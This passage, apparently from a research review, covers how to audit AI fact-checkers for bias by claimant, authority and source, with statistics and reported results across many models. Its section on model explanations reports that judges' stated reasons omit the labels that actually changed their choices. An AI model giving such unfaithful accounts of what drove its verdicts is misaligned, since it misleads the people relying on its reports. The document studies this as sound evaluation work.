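Each version should go to the model in a separate conversation, as in Loi's later experiment. In a shared conversation, like those in Loi's audit, the model's input includes its earlier ratings. The model may then repeat a rating because it gave that rating before, or change it because the name stands out when the rest of the text is repeated.

The tester can record a label, a numerical rating or a token probability. A label is what readers usually see, but it hides any change that doesn't cross the threshold. A rating, such as 0 for certainly true and 100 for certainly false, shows smaller changes and works with nearly any model. A token probability comes from the model's own distribution over its next word. AlDahoul and Zaki read the probabilities of "True" and "False" at the point where the answer should appear and calculated

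p = P(False) / [P(True) + P(False)]

Measuring the label's log-odds from token probabilities is the most sensitive of the three methods, and it involves no random sampling. Yang and colleagues used a similar measure on short biographies of professors and nurses. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit in Qwen3-32B, yet it produced only 0.7 percentage points more flips than a paraphrase did. However, many commercial services don't release token probabilities, and the method doesn't suit models that reason before they answer. A sensible audit records the label and the most sensitive other measure available.

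When the model samples its answers, Miller (2024) advises asking each question several times and averaging the results (*Adding Error Bars to Evals*). Miller warns against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, just to reduce noise. At temperature zero, a model with a 0.51 probability of answering "true" always answers "true", and one with a 0.49 probability always answers "false", so a trivial shift in probability reverses the verdict.

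The other settings should match the deployed system, including whether the model reasons before answering. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a reasoning model on harmful advice and found that its answers looked almost unaffected until Kaplan switched the reasoning off. The experiment did not test claimants, but it shows that this setting can hide an effect. AlDahoul and Zaki tested Claude models with reasoning disabled, so their results for those models may not hold for a checker that reasons.

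### Flip rate and net gap

Suppose a tester has *n* minimal pairs, each with one version from claimant A and one from claimant B. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which the model answers "false" only for A, and *c* the number in which it answers "false" only for B. Then

flip rate = (b + c) / n

net gap = (b − c) / n

Here is an invented result for 1,000 pairs:

| | "False" when from B | "True" when from B |
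|---|---|---|
| "False" when from A | 350 | 100 |
| "True" when from A | 100 | 450 |

Suppose a model checks 1,000 claims, each attributed to two different claimants in turn, and labels 450 false for each claimant. The net gap is zero, but if the verdict changes in 200 of the pairs, the flip rate is 20%. Chalehchaleh and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3.2 3B, which changed its label on 23.6% of statements when the speaker's job title switched between male and female. About 12.9% of statements flipped against men and 10.7% against women, so the net gap was only 2.2 points.

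Some of those flips are certainly noise. The models ran with their default sampling settings, and the published flip rates don't subtract the changes that would occur on a rerun. AlDahoul and Zaki ran their label prompts through the Claude models twice, which they hadn't planned to do, and the two runs agreed on only 96 to 97% of verdicts. So those models could show a flip rate of 3% with no change of claimant. The net gaps were the same in both runs, because random flips tend to cancel.

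Kaplan recommends planning from the start to compare two samples from the same unchanged model. This check for sampling noise is necessary but not sufficient. In one medical dataset, Yang and colleagues found that the difference exceeded this noise in 14 of 24 comparisons, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase.

### Crossed designs

Verdict flips in opposite directions may also follow a pattern. A model could rate claims about taxes false more often when they come from women, and claims about childcare false more often when they come from men. These effects could cancel out in an average over both subjects. To detect them, a tester can use a crossed design, which pairs each of two sources with each of two texts. The tester then subtracts the gap in verdicts between the sources on one text from the gap on the other. The result, called the interaction, is zero if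 the source makes the same difference to both texts.

Loi's experiment provides an example, using ratings of argument strength from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol:

| Argument | From CODEPINK, an anti-war group | From College Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.280 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.021 |

The interaction is −0.280 − 0.021 = −0.301. If we averaged over the two texts, we would conclude that the model favours College Republicans by about 0.13, but neither row shows a difference close to that.

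An interaction can appear in probabilities even when the model gives the claimant a constant weight, because, as in the earlier Bayes example, that weight produces a smaller gap when the evidence is strong. A tester should therefore repeat the calculation in log-odds, where a constant weight gives a constant gap. The interaction in Loi's example remains after this check, as the gaps between the mean ratings become −1.15 and +0.11.

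### How many pairs

Small effects need large tests. Suppose that 2% of pairs flip, about the rate that AlDahoul and Zaki found for jobs in OLMo-2 32B, and that the tester wants to detect a net gap of half a percentage point. That would mean 1.25% of pairs flipping one way and 0.75% the other. With one answer per version, Miller's formula for paired comparisons comes down to

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × v / δ²

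Here δ is the smallest gap the tester wants to detect and *v* is the variance of the difference within a pair. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size δ. With labels, the difference within a pair is always 1, −1 or 0, so *v* is almost exactly the flip rate:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.02 / 0.005² ≈ 6,300 pairs

Even then, the tester should expect only about 79 flips one way and 47 the other, so the conclusion depends on some 126 pairs. The number needed rises quickly when the model is noisier:

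| Flip rate | Pairs to detect a gap of 0.5 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6,300 | 1,600 | 390 |
| 5% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 980 |
| 15% | 47,100 | 11,800 | 2,900 |

These figures assume independent pairs. Testing 800 claims with four posters each provides less information than testing 3,200 separate claims, because answers about the same claim tend to be similar. Miller found that allowing for such clusters could triple the standard error, which would mean nine times as many questions for the same precision. Adding claims is usually better than adding posters.

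The usual significance test for labels is McNemar's, which compares *b* with *c* and ignores the pairs that agree. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* recommends the "mid-p" or asymptotic version over the exact conditional version, which needs more pairs. The free program G*Power can calculate the sample size, as *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains. For the example here, the inputs are an odds ratio of 1.67 and a discordant share of 0.02.

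Researchers who report "no effect" should also state how large an effect their test could have missed. AlDahoul and Zaki describe the verdicts of the fully trained OLMo-2 32B as balanced between lower-status and higher-status posters. The net gap was −0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +0.5, so a gap of half a point in either direction is still possible.

### Fixing the analysis and confirming the result

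A tester makes many choices, including the model, prompt, settings and rule for reading the answer. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) uses its title term for cases where such choices lead to false conclusions, whether or not the researcher intended it. The usual safeguard is to write a plan before collecting data. For a claimant test, the plan should contain the claims, the claimant pairs, the full prompts and settings, the main measure, the treatment of unusable answers and the smallest gap that matters. It should also state which effects count as justified, unjustified or disputed.

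Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out a weakness in preregistration: a researcher can try many prompts on an available model before registering the best one. They propose registering the plan and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. To test this, they ran 11 configurations on two tasks in which the true effect was zero, such as looking for AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020. When a configuration produced a false effect in one model, it failed to do so in the next model 73.9% of the time on one task and 72.7% on the other.

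This suits claims about language models in general, but it suits the audit of a particular checker less well, because a real effect in today's model may be absent from the next one. An auditor can instead confirm the result on new claims with the same model. AlDahoul and Zaki did this for OLMo-2 32B and estimated an effect of 0.043 on the first 1,000 claims and 0.033 on 792 new ones. They fixed and dated their rules before each run but didn't register them publicly.

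A confirmed result still applies only to the models tested. Tülu-3 70B and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct were trained from the same base model, but only Tülu-3 showed the job effect. AlDahoul and Zaki therefore recommend testing several post-training recipes, ideally on a shared base model, before generalising.

### How a test can mislead

Without a positive control, a test that finds no effect may simply be unable to detect one. AlDahoul and Zaki's positive control was an account line saying that two of the poster's earlier posts had been rated false. All seven commercial models they tested reacted to it on the main measure, which was a rating for six of them and a token probability for GPT-4o. But on one-word verdicts, the control failed for Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their one-word verdicts may really be that stable, but a test using only those verdicts couldn't have shown that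 these models considered the account information at all. Kaplan also uses graded doses to see whether the measurement rises with the strength of the cause. A claimant test could do the same by varying the number of earlier posts rated false.

**Reactions to irrelevant details.** Training changed one model's reaction to a favourite-colour emoji by up to 0.029, as much as it changed the reaction to a job. AlDahoul and Zaki therefore estimated σ, the typical size of such meaningless changes beyond sampling error. They counted a change Δ in the job effect, with standard error SE, only if

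Δ − 1.96 × √(SE² + σ²) > 0

For example, a change of 0.020 with a standard error of 0.008 passes if σ is zero and fails if σ is also 0.008. Auditors of a single model can apply the same rule to the gap itself, using star signs or favourite colours as the comparison.

Rescaling the gap between claimants to account for a model's improvement can make a small change look like a substantial new bias. Post-training usually makes a model better at separating true claims from false ones, and its probabilities spread out. One correction multiplies the old gap by the improvement in discernment, then subtracts the result from the new gap. If the gap was −0.04 before training and −0.03 after, while discernment rose 2.5-fold, the raw change is 0.01, but the rescaled change is −0.03 − (2.5 × −0.04) = 0.07. AlDahoul and Zaki mistakenly used this correction with a smaller OLMo-2 model, where the rescaled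 effect was 0.069 and the raw change 0.011. On new claims the raw change was −0.007. They now recommend the raw change as the main result, with rescaled versions only as a sensitivity check.

A model can answer in the right format without being able to tell true from false. The blind condition reveals this. AlDahoul and Zaki required a minimum difference between a model's answers to false and true claims, and at least half of its probability on the answer words. Five of the 11 model families and sizes they tried failed at least one requirement, counting the positive control as a requirement too. One of them, Olmo-3.1 32B, put no more than 3% of its probability on "True" and "False" after training, so *p* was a ratio of two tiny numbers. A strong tendency toward one answer is also a warning sign, because if a model calls nearly everything false, few verdicts can flip, and a low flip rate isn't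 evidence of fairness. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini showed such a tendency, calling 68 to 70% of true claims false.

A model may treat the attribution as doubtful, which is different from treating the claim as doubtful. *Unequal Verdicts* includes the variant "Former Female President", although the United States has never had a female president. In Loi's audit, Claude Sonnet 4 lowered its rating of an argument when it was attributed to a German political foundation, and gave as its reason that the attribution might not be authentic. A tester can ask the model, in a separate request, how likely each source is to have made each statement, and then check whether the implausible pairs account for most of the gap in verdicts.

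LIAR dates from 2017 and PolitiFact's ratings are public, so current models have probably seen many of these claims alongside their ratings. If a model has memorized a claim's rating, the claimant's identity will probably have less influence on its verdict, and the test may understate the effect on new posts. The model may also have memorized who actually made the claim. Researchers can check for these problems by comparing results on claims from before and after the model's training cutoff, and by asking the model to name the speaker in the blind condition.

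AlDahoul and Zaki's prompts contained an account and a post, but no search results. A deployed checker that searches may find direct evidence, which should shrink the gap between claimants, or material about the claimant, which could widen it. Text can also sway a model merely because it is presented as a retrieved source. In Hu and Qu's experiment, models abandoned 80.4% of correct answers when the wrong answer appeared as a retrieved reference, against 66.5% when it had no source. A tester can run the pairs once with identical saved documents for both claimants, to isolate the verdict step, and once with live search, to test the whole system. In the live run, the tester can read the search queries to see whether the checker looked up the claim or the person.

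### Why the model's reasons are not enough

Reading a model's explanations can't replace these tests, though it would take much less work. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) show why in *The Silent Judge*. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two responses and give a short reason, using 100 pairs of answers to questions and 100 pairs of stories. They labelled each response, for example as "expert" or "unknown source", and then swapped the labels.

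On the question-answering pairs, GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it had the expert label and 44% when the second answer had it. With labels dating the answers to 2025 or 1950, the figures were 72% and 42%. Yet none of the explanations, from either model in any condition, mentioned a label. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead. (The paper defines its "verdict shift rate" as a share of flips, but the published numbers are net gaps. The expert label therefore changed at least 18% of the choices, and possibly more.)

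The judges were comparing quality, not truth, and the prompt's instruction to consider correctness and clarity may have steered their explanations away from the labels. But Hu and Qu found a similar pattern on factual questions. When models abandoned a correct answer, their explanations usually cited the subject matter and didn't mention the inserted lines.

Explanations can still suggest what to test. Some of the models in Loi's audit mentioned the source, which gave Loi the hypothesis for the later experiment. But an explanation that doesn't mention the claimant is no evidence that the claimant had no influence. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) checks models' statements about what influenced them and then trains models on the results, but the checks still rely on comparing answers to two prompts, one with a piece of information and one without it.

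## Test results for nationality, party, gender and occupation

Researchers have varied the claimant's nationality, party, gender and occupation, but they haven't all asked models the same question. AlDahoul and Zaki asked whether claims were true, as did Chalehchaleh and colleagues. Most of the other experiments asked how far a model agreed with an opinion, how strong it found an argument, or which side it thought a statement took. The average effects on truth verdicts are small. The striking results come from questions with no factual answer, so they are weaker evidence about fact-checking than they first appear.

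### A poster's job

AlDahoul and Zaki compared six open models before and after post-training to find out whether it makes models doubt people in lower-status jobs. They showed each version 1,792 PolitiFact claims under randomised profiles. They then measured the job gap, which is how much more a model doubts a claim from someone like a line cook than the same claim from someone like an accountant.

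The gap grew by more than meaningless drift in two models, by 0.021 on the probit scale in Tülu-3 70B and by 0.023 in OLMo-2 32B. Each increase is just under one percentage point for a claim the model considers about as likely true as false. The two models have different base models (the versions before post-training), but both went through Tülu-3, an openly published post-training recipe. Meta's own post-training of the Llama model underlying Tülu-3 70B changed the gap by only −0.002. Alibaba's and Mistral's post-training had no reliable effect either. Google's Gemma 3 27B failed the positive control, so its result doesn't count.

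Expertise doesn't seem to explain the effect. The higher-status jobs included physicians, who do know more about some claims, but in OLMo-2 32B the change was about as large against accountants (0.035) and executives (0.031) as against physicians (0.034). It was also 0.031 on claims unrelated to health. For example, one test claim concerns Connecticut's slot machine revenue, and a logistics executive has no better information about that than a line cook. Under the sorting rule given earlier, this effect is unjustified.

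Post-training's shift against lower-status posters was partly the loss of an earlier advantage. Before post-training, OLMo-2 32B slightly favoured these posters, with a gap of −0.009 on a new set of minimal pairs. Afterwards the gap was +0.014, or about half a percentage point of extra doubt about their claims. The base model's flips in true/false labels also favoured lower-status posters, by 0.9 points, and post-training brought the two groups almost level.

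### Noticing a job and using it

Training could have caused this reversal by making the model more sensitive to jobs, or the model might have registered them all along and begun to treat a lower-status job as a sign of falsehood. To investigate this, AlDahoul and Zaki examined the internals of OLMo-2 32B at four stages: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (training to imitate example conversations), the model after preference tuning (training to favour the better of two responses), and the final version.

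As a model processes a prompt, each layer adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. The researchers recorded these numbers just before the model answered, for posters who differed only in their job, and trained simple classifiers called probes to identify the job from the numbers. The probes were almost perfectly accurate at every stage, including in the base model.

The probes already had perfect scores, so they alone couldn't show whether the signal had become stronger. The researchers therefore subtracted the average numbers for higher-status versions from those for lower-status versions. The length of the resulting "status direction" indicates how strongly the model represents the job. That length didn't grow with training, and the direction stayed roughly the same. This is the main evidence that training did not strengthen the model's representation of jobs.

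To see how the model used the poster's job, AlDahoul and Zaki kept the prompt the same and steered the model by adding some of the status direction to its residual stream. The table shows the effect of steering by the average difference between lower-status and higher-status posters, alongside the gap without steering. Positive numbers mean a shift toward "false".

| OLMo-2 32B | Effect of the push toward lower status | Actual job gap |
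|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.0097 | −0.0092 |
| Final model | +0.0116 | +0.0137 |

The same kind of push moved the base model toward "true" and the final model toward "false", and in both models it roughly reproduced the real gap. Any push of that size might have changed the answer, so the researchers also tried 40 random directions of equal length and a direction for the poster's star sign. Neither had a comparable effect.

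To see what had changed between the two models, they also used the difference between false and true claims to calculate a direction that represents falsehood. In the base model's deeper layers, the status direction pointed partly away from it, with a cosine of −0.24 (0 would mean unrelated and −1 exactly opposite). That opposition disappeared during supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example conversations. The job gap was already +0.010 after this stage, so supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the reversal.

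This account is fairly convincing for OLMo-2 32B. After a different planned test narrowly failed, AlDahoul and Zaki found the pattern in 400 claims. They then set their predictions in advance and confirmed all of them on 400 new claims. They haven't shown the same mechanism in Tülu-3 70B. They also don't know which training examples caused the mechanism. A word search of 866,138 example conversations found only 57 claims from someone in a named lower-status job, and no collection of examples clearly paired such jobs with replies expressing doubt.

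### Seven commercial models

On 10 October 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki sent 800 claims to seven commercial models, again changing only the poster's job. Positive numbers in the table mean that the models doubted posters with lower-status jobs more.

| Model | Gap in rating of falsehood, 0 to 100 | Gap in "false" verdicts, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.14 | −0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.12 | −0.81 |
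| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.62 | −1.07 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.71 | −0.62 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.20 | −0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.024 (probit scale) | −0.44 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.08 | 0.00 |

None of the models doubted lower-status posters more. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured them slightly, and its result was the only one to remain significant after a correction for testing seven models. For the six models that gave ratings, the 95% intervals exclude extra doubt of more than 0.6 points, whereas a record of two false posts raised the ratings by 1.3 to 7.0 points. The right-hand column is weaker evidence, since one-word verdicts from three of the models didn't change even when the poster had that record.

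### Party and gender on factual claims

AlDahoul and Zaki also tested party in a secondary analysis of 552 politically neutral claims. The poster's biography included "Proud Democrat", "Proud Republican" or no party label. Post-training shifted Tülu-3 70B by 0.064 toward doubting Republicans more than Democrats, and Llama-3.1 70B by 0.021. It shifted OLMo-2 32B by 0.024 in the opposite direction. Tülu-3 70B and OLMo-2 32B share a post-training recipe, so the direction seems to depend on the base model.

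The shift in Tülu-3 70B is about 2.6 percentage points near even odds, roughly three times the effect of occupation in the same model. This deserves a follow-up, although it measures how training changed the gap, not the gap's final size. In three of the model families, posts with the Democratic label also drew fewer "false" judgments than posts with no label. AlDahoul and Zaki suggest this may reflect a reaction to people who disclose their politics, whatever their party.

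For gender, Chalehchaleh and colleagues tested 8,243 statements from LIAR, of which 3,438 were false. They ran GPT-4.1 Mini and five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, five times each. When the speaker's job title changed between male and female, 6.5 to 23.6% of verdicts flipped, but the net gaps were much smaller. Gemma-3 12B and Llama-3.1 8B each rated 2.3 percentage points more statements false when they were attributed to men, about the same as the gap already described in Llama-3.2 3B. Phi-4 14B and Qwen-3 14B rated more statements false when they were attributed to women, by 0.8 and 0.7 points. The gap in GPT-4.1 Mini was 0.3 points and not statistically significant.

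The net gaps are more trustworthy than the flip rates, which include sampling noise. The gaps have no common direction, which is evidence against all six models having absorbed the same stereotype from their training text.

Comparisons with the gender-neutral titles are harder to interpret. Gemma-3 12B called statements false 3.3 points more often for men and 1.0 point more often for women than when the title gave no gender. On 7.4% of statements, GPT-4.1 Mini gave the two gendered versions the same verdict and the neutral version a different one. Each gendered version was the exception less than half as often. Chalehchaleh and colleagues suggest that explicit mentions of gender may trigger safety training that makes the model more consistent. But people seldom write "male judge", so the models may have reacted to the unusual phrasing.

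### Agreement with opinions

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) measured models' agreement with statements, not whether the statements were true. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 disputed topics. All four then rated all 4,800 statements under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source, and the others attributed the statement to an AI model, "a person" or a person from France, China or the United States.

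When statements had no named source, the models rated their agreement with most of them above 90 on a 100-point scale. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. Agreement fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by 6.2 points. On three topics in international politics (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza), its average drop was 24.4 points, compared with 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

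The best-known example from this experiment is a statement by Grok 2 in favour of recognising Taiwan as an independent state. DeepSeek Reasoner gave it 85 when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to "a person from China". The model's explanation was that a Chinese speaker would be expected to follow the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Germani and Spitale chose this case to illustrate the effect, so the averages are a better guide to its usual size.

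In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) collected 1,075 posts on X by Pedro Sánchez (centre-left), Alberto Núñez Feijóo (centre-right) and Santiago Abascal (radical right), the leaders of Spain's three main parties. They removed names and parties from the text, then showed the model gpt-oss-20b every post under each leader's name and under no name. The model played 791 invented people with different values and said whether each would support the post (+1), be neutral (0) or reject it (−1).

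Naming any leader reduced support, by an average of 0.10 for Sánchez, 0.10 for Feijóo and 0.19 for Abascal, although 65 to 70% of responses stayed the same. Sánchez and Feijóo have the same average, but the table shows that groups of simulated readers reacted to them in opposite ways. Yeste and colleagues formed these groups by asking the model, in a separate request, where each reader would place themselves between left and right.

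| Simulated readers | Under Sánchez's name | Under Feijóo's name | Under Abascal's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.047 | −0.116 | −0.288 |
| Centre | −0.123 | −0.121 | −0.195 |
| Right | −0.129 | −0.049 | −0.072 |

The prompt for judging posts never stated a reader's politics, so the model must have connected the values in each profile with the leaders. A simulated reader should make that connection, but a fact-checker doesn't normally simulate a reader. The result still matters for fact-checkers because it shows that even a fairly small model has detailed expectations about who says what.

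Those expectations can go out of date. In all 23 monthly surveys up to the model's knowledge cutoff in June 2024, the simulated readers ranked the leaders in the same order as Spanish respondents on the left, centre and right. From January 2025 onward, the order matched among right-wing respondents in only 4 of the 20 surveys, as Abascal gained on Feijóo.

### Argument strength and stance

In Loi's preregistered experiment, five chat models and an evaluation system called Jev rated the strength of the arguments in six short texts. There was one text on each side of three subjects: US policy on AI, Germany's debt brake and nuclear energy in Switzerland. The experiment produced 2,976 usable ratings.

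In the earlier example, where the interaction was −0.301, GPT-6 Sol rated the national-security argument 0.28 lower when it was attributed to CODEPINK than when it was attributed to College Republicans, but rated the civil-rights argument about the same for both. The effect of the source therefore depended on which argument was attributed to it. A fixed penalty for CODEPINK cannot explain this result, because it would have lowered the group's ratings on both arguments. Nor can a weaker national-security text, which would have lowered both groups' ratings equally.

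Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Sol each had an interaction larger than 0.05 in at least one German and at least one Swiss comparison. GPT-4o and Jev had interactions below 0.05 on every pair that Loi tested with them, which suggests that any effect was small but doesn't prove that there was none.

*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) tested whether party names affect stance labelling, a different task from fact-checking. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models judged whether 200 statements from Austrian election manifestos were positive, negative or neutral about immigration. The models saw each statement without a party name and with each of four party names. Naming the Greens made a "positive" answer 13.9 percentage points more likely than naming no party, and naming the centre-left Social Democrats made it 6.7 points more likely. Naming the far-right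 Freedom Party made a "negative" answer 17.2 points more likely.

These figures come from the paper's most cautious statistical model. With the method an earlier study used for human coders, the Green label raised "positive" answers by 45.6 points in the language models and 22 points in the human coders. The human coders reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party, while the language models also reacted to the two centrist parties.

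Vallejo Vera and Driggers call this bias, but some of it may be reasonable interpretation. One of the statements, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy," is vague by itself, but a reader who knows that the Freedom Party wrote it has some grounds for expecting restrictions. In such cases the party changes what the sentence probably means, which is the first thing a tester should check under the sorting rule. The effect is harder to defend when the statement's position is already clear.

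### Dislike, surprise or doubt about the attribution

A lower rating for a named source could reflect bias against the source's group, a position that is unusual for that source, or a judgement that the quotation may be fake. A builder would need to respond differently to each. Bias against a group is unjustified, but questioning a suspicious quotation may be sensible if the checker keeps that separate from its verdict on the claim.

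Dislike of a claimant should lower support for their claims on every subject. Abascal's name came close to this pattern, lowering average support on all four topics that Yeste and colleagues tested. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, swapped the names of people, countries and companies in sentences whose wording already determined the right answer. Across 16 open models, right-wing politicians received less favourable labels than left-wing ones. Larger models showed more of this bias, and instruction tuning (a form of post-training) reduced it. The politicians were the subjects of the sentences, not the claimants, so the result supports an explanation based on dislike but doesn't show that dislike affects fact-checks.

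Dislike doesn't explain the results for Chinese speakers so easily. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a person from China than with unattributed ones (by 1.2 points) and slightly less with those attributed to an American (by 1.5 points). Mistral showed the same pattern. A general prejudice against Chinese speakers should not reverse when the subject changes. CODEPINK's ratings are also hard to explain by dislike, since Sol gave its civil-rights argument full credit.

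Surprise fits these cases better. Many readers would expect an anti-war group to write about civil rights and would be puzzled to see it make a national-security case. DeepSeek Reasoner provides another example. It gave 50 to a statement supporting Taiwan's independence without a source, but 0 when the prompt named DeepSeek Reasoner itself as the author, and it objected that the position contradicted the One-China policy. In the Spanish experiment, the penalties were smallest when the name on the post was the true author's and largest when the post could hardly have come from that leader, such as a post that speaks for the government under an opposition leader's name. (These groups contain different posts, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

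But surprise doesn't explain the whole effect, because support fell by 0.07 to 0.09 even under the true author's name. Posts about corruption lost support among left, centre and right-wing readers under every name, perhaps because an accusation looks more like a partisan attack once a politician has signed it. Loi also compared the far-right party AfD with the youth organisation Junge Liberale, two German sources that should take the same side on the debt brake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still treated them differently, so a simple rule that penalises sources for leaving their side doesn't fit the results.

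Doubt about authenticity is the hardest explanation to isolate, because the attributions that look forged are also the surprising ones. Yeste and colleagues told the model to treat every attribution as given, and the penalties still appeared. This is some evidence that doubt about authenticity doesn't fully explain the penalties, though a model may not follow such an instruction completely. DeepSeek Reasoner's explanation for the Taiwan score was that a Chinese person should not hold that view, and it did not mention any doubt that the person said it. This suggests that the model judged whether the view was proper for the speaker instead of whether it agreed.

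The fit between speaker and position best explains the largest effects, and a general penalty for some groups probably contributes to the smaller, more persistent ones. None of the experiments varied these two factors separately while holding authenticity fixed. A better test would use real statements that surprised people when they were made, tell the model that a recording confirms them, and compare them with equally well-documented statements that surprised no one.

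### Why opinion tasks show larger effects

| Test | What the model judged | Claimant cue | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlDahoul and Zaki, commercial models | Truth | Job | At most 0.7 on a 100-point rating |
| Chalehchaleh and colleagues | Truth | Gender | Net gap of up to 2.3 percentage points |
| Germani and Spitale | Agreement | Person from China | Up to 6.2 points of 100 overall, and 24.4 on international politics |
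| Yeste and colleagues | Support by simulated readers | Party leader | 0.10 to 0.19 on a scale from −1 to +1 |
| Loi | Argument strength | Political group | 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, in the leading example |
| Vallejo Vera and Driggers | Stance on immigration | Party | 13.9 points more "positive" for the Greens, 17.2 more "negative" for the Freedom Party |

The opinion tasks show larger effects than the truth tests, but the comparison is not fair because the scales and models differ. The most important difference is that the truth tests mostly varied jobs and genders, which have little to do with the claims, while the opinion tests varied nationalities and parties that people associate with particular views. In Tülu-3 70B, party had a larger effect than job even though both were tested on factual claims, so the type of claimant probably explains part of the difference. The subject matters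 too, since nationality changed agreement by only a point or two for Gaza.

There are still good reasons to expect a real difference between factual claims and political opinions. A model often has some information about a factual claim, and the earlier Bayes calculation showed that when the evidence is strong, the claimant's identity should have little effect. There is no comparable evidence to settle whether to agree with a political position. People also expect certain speakers to hold certain opinions, so a speaker can be surprising, whereas hardly anyone has expectations about which occupations make claims about slot-machine revenue.

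*Label Over Logic?* (2026) offers indirect support. It found that source labels biased people's judgments of logical fallacies more than models' judgments, the reverse of what Vallejo Vera and Driggers found for stances on immigration. A model can judge a fallacy, like a factual claim, by something other than who said it. Chalehchaleh and colleagues also found that five of their six models changed their verdicts more often on true statements than on false ones, and they suggest that gender has more influence when a claim contains nothing obviously wrong. However, an uncertain model would also change its verdicts more often if rerun on the same input.

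A simple, direct test would be to show the same model the same statements from the same claimants and ask, in separate requests, whether each is true and whether the model agrees. Until someone does this, we can't reliably predict a checker's errors from the Taiwan example. The small effects on PolitiFact claims also may not apply to every post, because users send reply bots many claims that mix fact with opinion.

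### Models that search

Several of these tests cover recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but they all provided the text and the source in the prompt. No published experiment appears to have swapped claimants while a current model searched the web.

The closest test is a check in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), which only simulated a web search. GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-5-Mini read that a named source had given a certain answer. One version of the prompt described the model as having searched the web and verified what the source said, and another described it as having found the statement as a search result. Over 8,000 trials, neither wording changed how the models weighed the source. With both wordings, how far the models moved toward a source's answer had no detectable relationship to the source's reliability.

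So telling these models that they have searched doesn't make them more careful about sources. Real documents could have a different effect. A search on a political statement might return the speaker's past positions. These could correct an outdated expectation, such as gpt-oss-20b's view of the Spanish leaders, but they could also make an unusual statement look even more out of character.

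## Test results for authority and popularity

A claimant's job or gender changes models' truth verdicts by a point or two at most. A label that vouches for an answer can have a much larger effect. When a note credits a wrong answer to a "verified source", many models drop most of the answers they had right. Nearly all of this evidence comes from quiz questions, where the model has to find an answer, rather than posts it has to judge.

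### A verified source with the wrong answer

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models trivia questions with two options, one right and one wrong. Each model answered once with no help and once with a note above the question, which read "According to the verified source, the answer is" and then named the wrong option. The researchers counted how many correct answers turned into the wrong answer in the note. (This counts changes in one direction only, unlike the flip rate defined earlier.)

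| Model | Wrong answers without the note | Wrong answers with the note | Correct answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 9.4% | 88.9% | 87.5% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 53.2% | 90.5% | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 18.2% | 66.0% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 22.9% | 71.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4 26B | 10.0% | 66.8% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 25.1% | 50.3% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 49.4% | 44.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.1% | 2.8% | 0.6% |

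Some of the answers that changed from correct to wrong concerned very well-known facts. For example, OLMo-3.1 changed its answer for Barack Obama's birth year from 1961 to 1959. Gemini-3.1-Pro is an exception, although the researchers could score only about 77% of its replies.

For the five open models, Kumar and Chopra also varied how authoritative the note sounded. The weakest version said "one source suggests" the answer might be the wrong one, and the strongest cited the verified source. In every model, the weakest version caused the fewest flips and the strongest caused the most. Gemma-4 answered wrongly about 13% of the time after the weakest version, 21% after "it is strongly suggested", and 66 to 67% after two versions that mentioned a verified source.

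It's still hard to say how much of this comes from the source. The baseline has no note, so the flips include any effect of the planted answer itself, which was large in Hu and Qu's test without a speaker. Comparing the wordings helps because every note names the same wrong answer, but the hedged note also makes a weaker claim. A cleaner test would compare "The answer is X" with "According to the verified source, the answer is X". Kumar and Chopra give one example of this comparison. Qwen3.5 correctly kept Louis IV and Louis V of France in the 10th century after the bare assertion but moved them to the 11th when the assertion was attributed to a verified source, though one selected example can't show how common this is.

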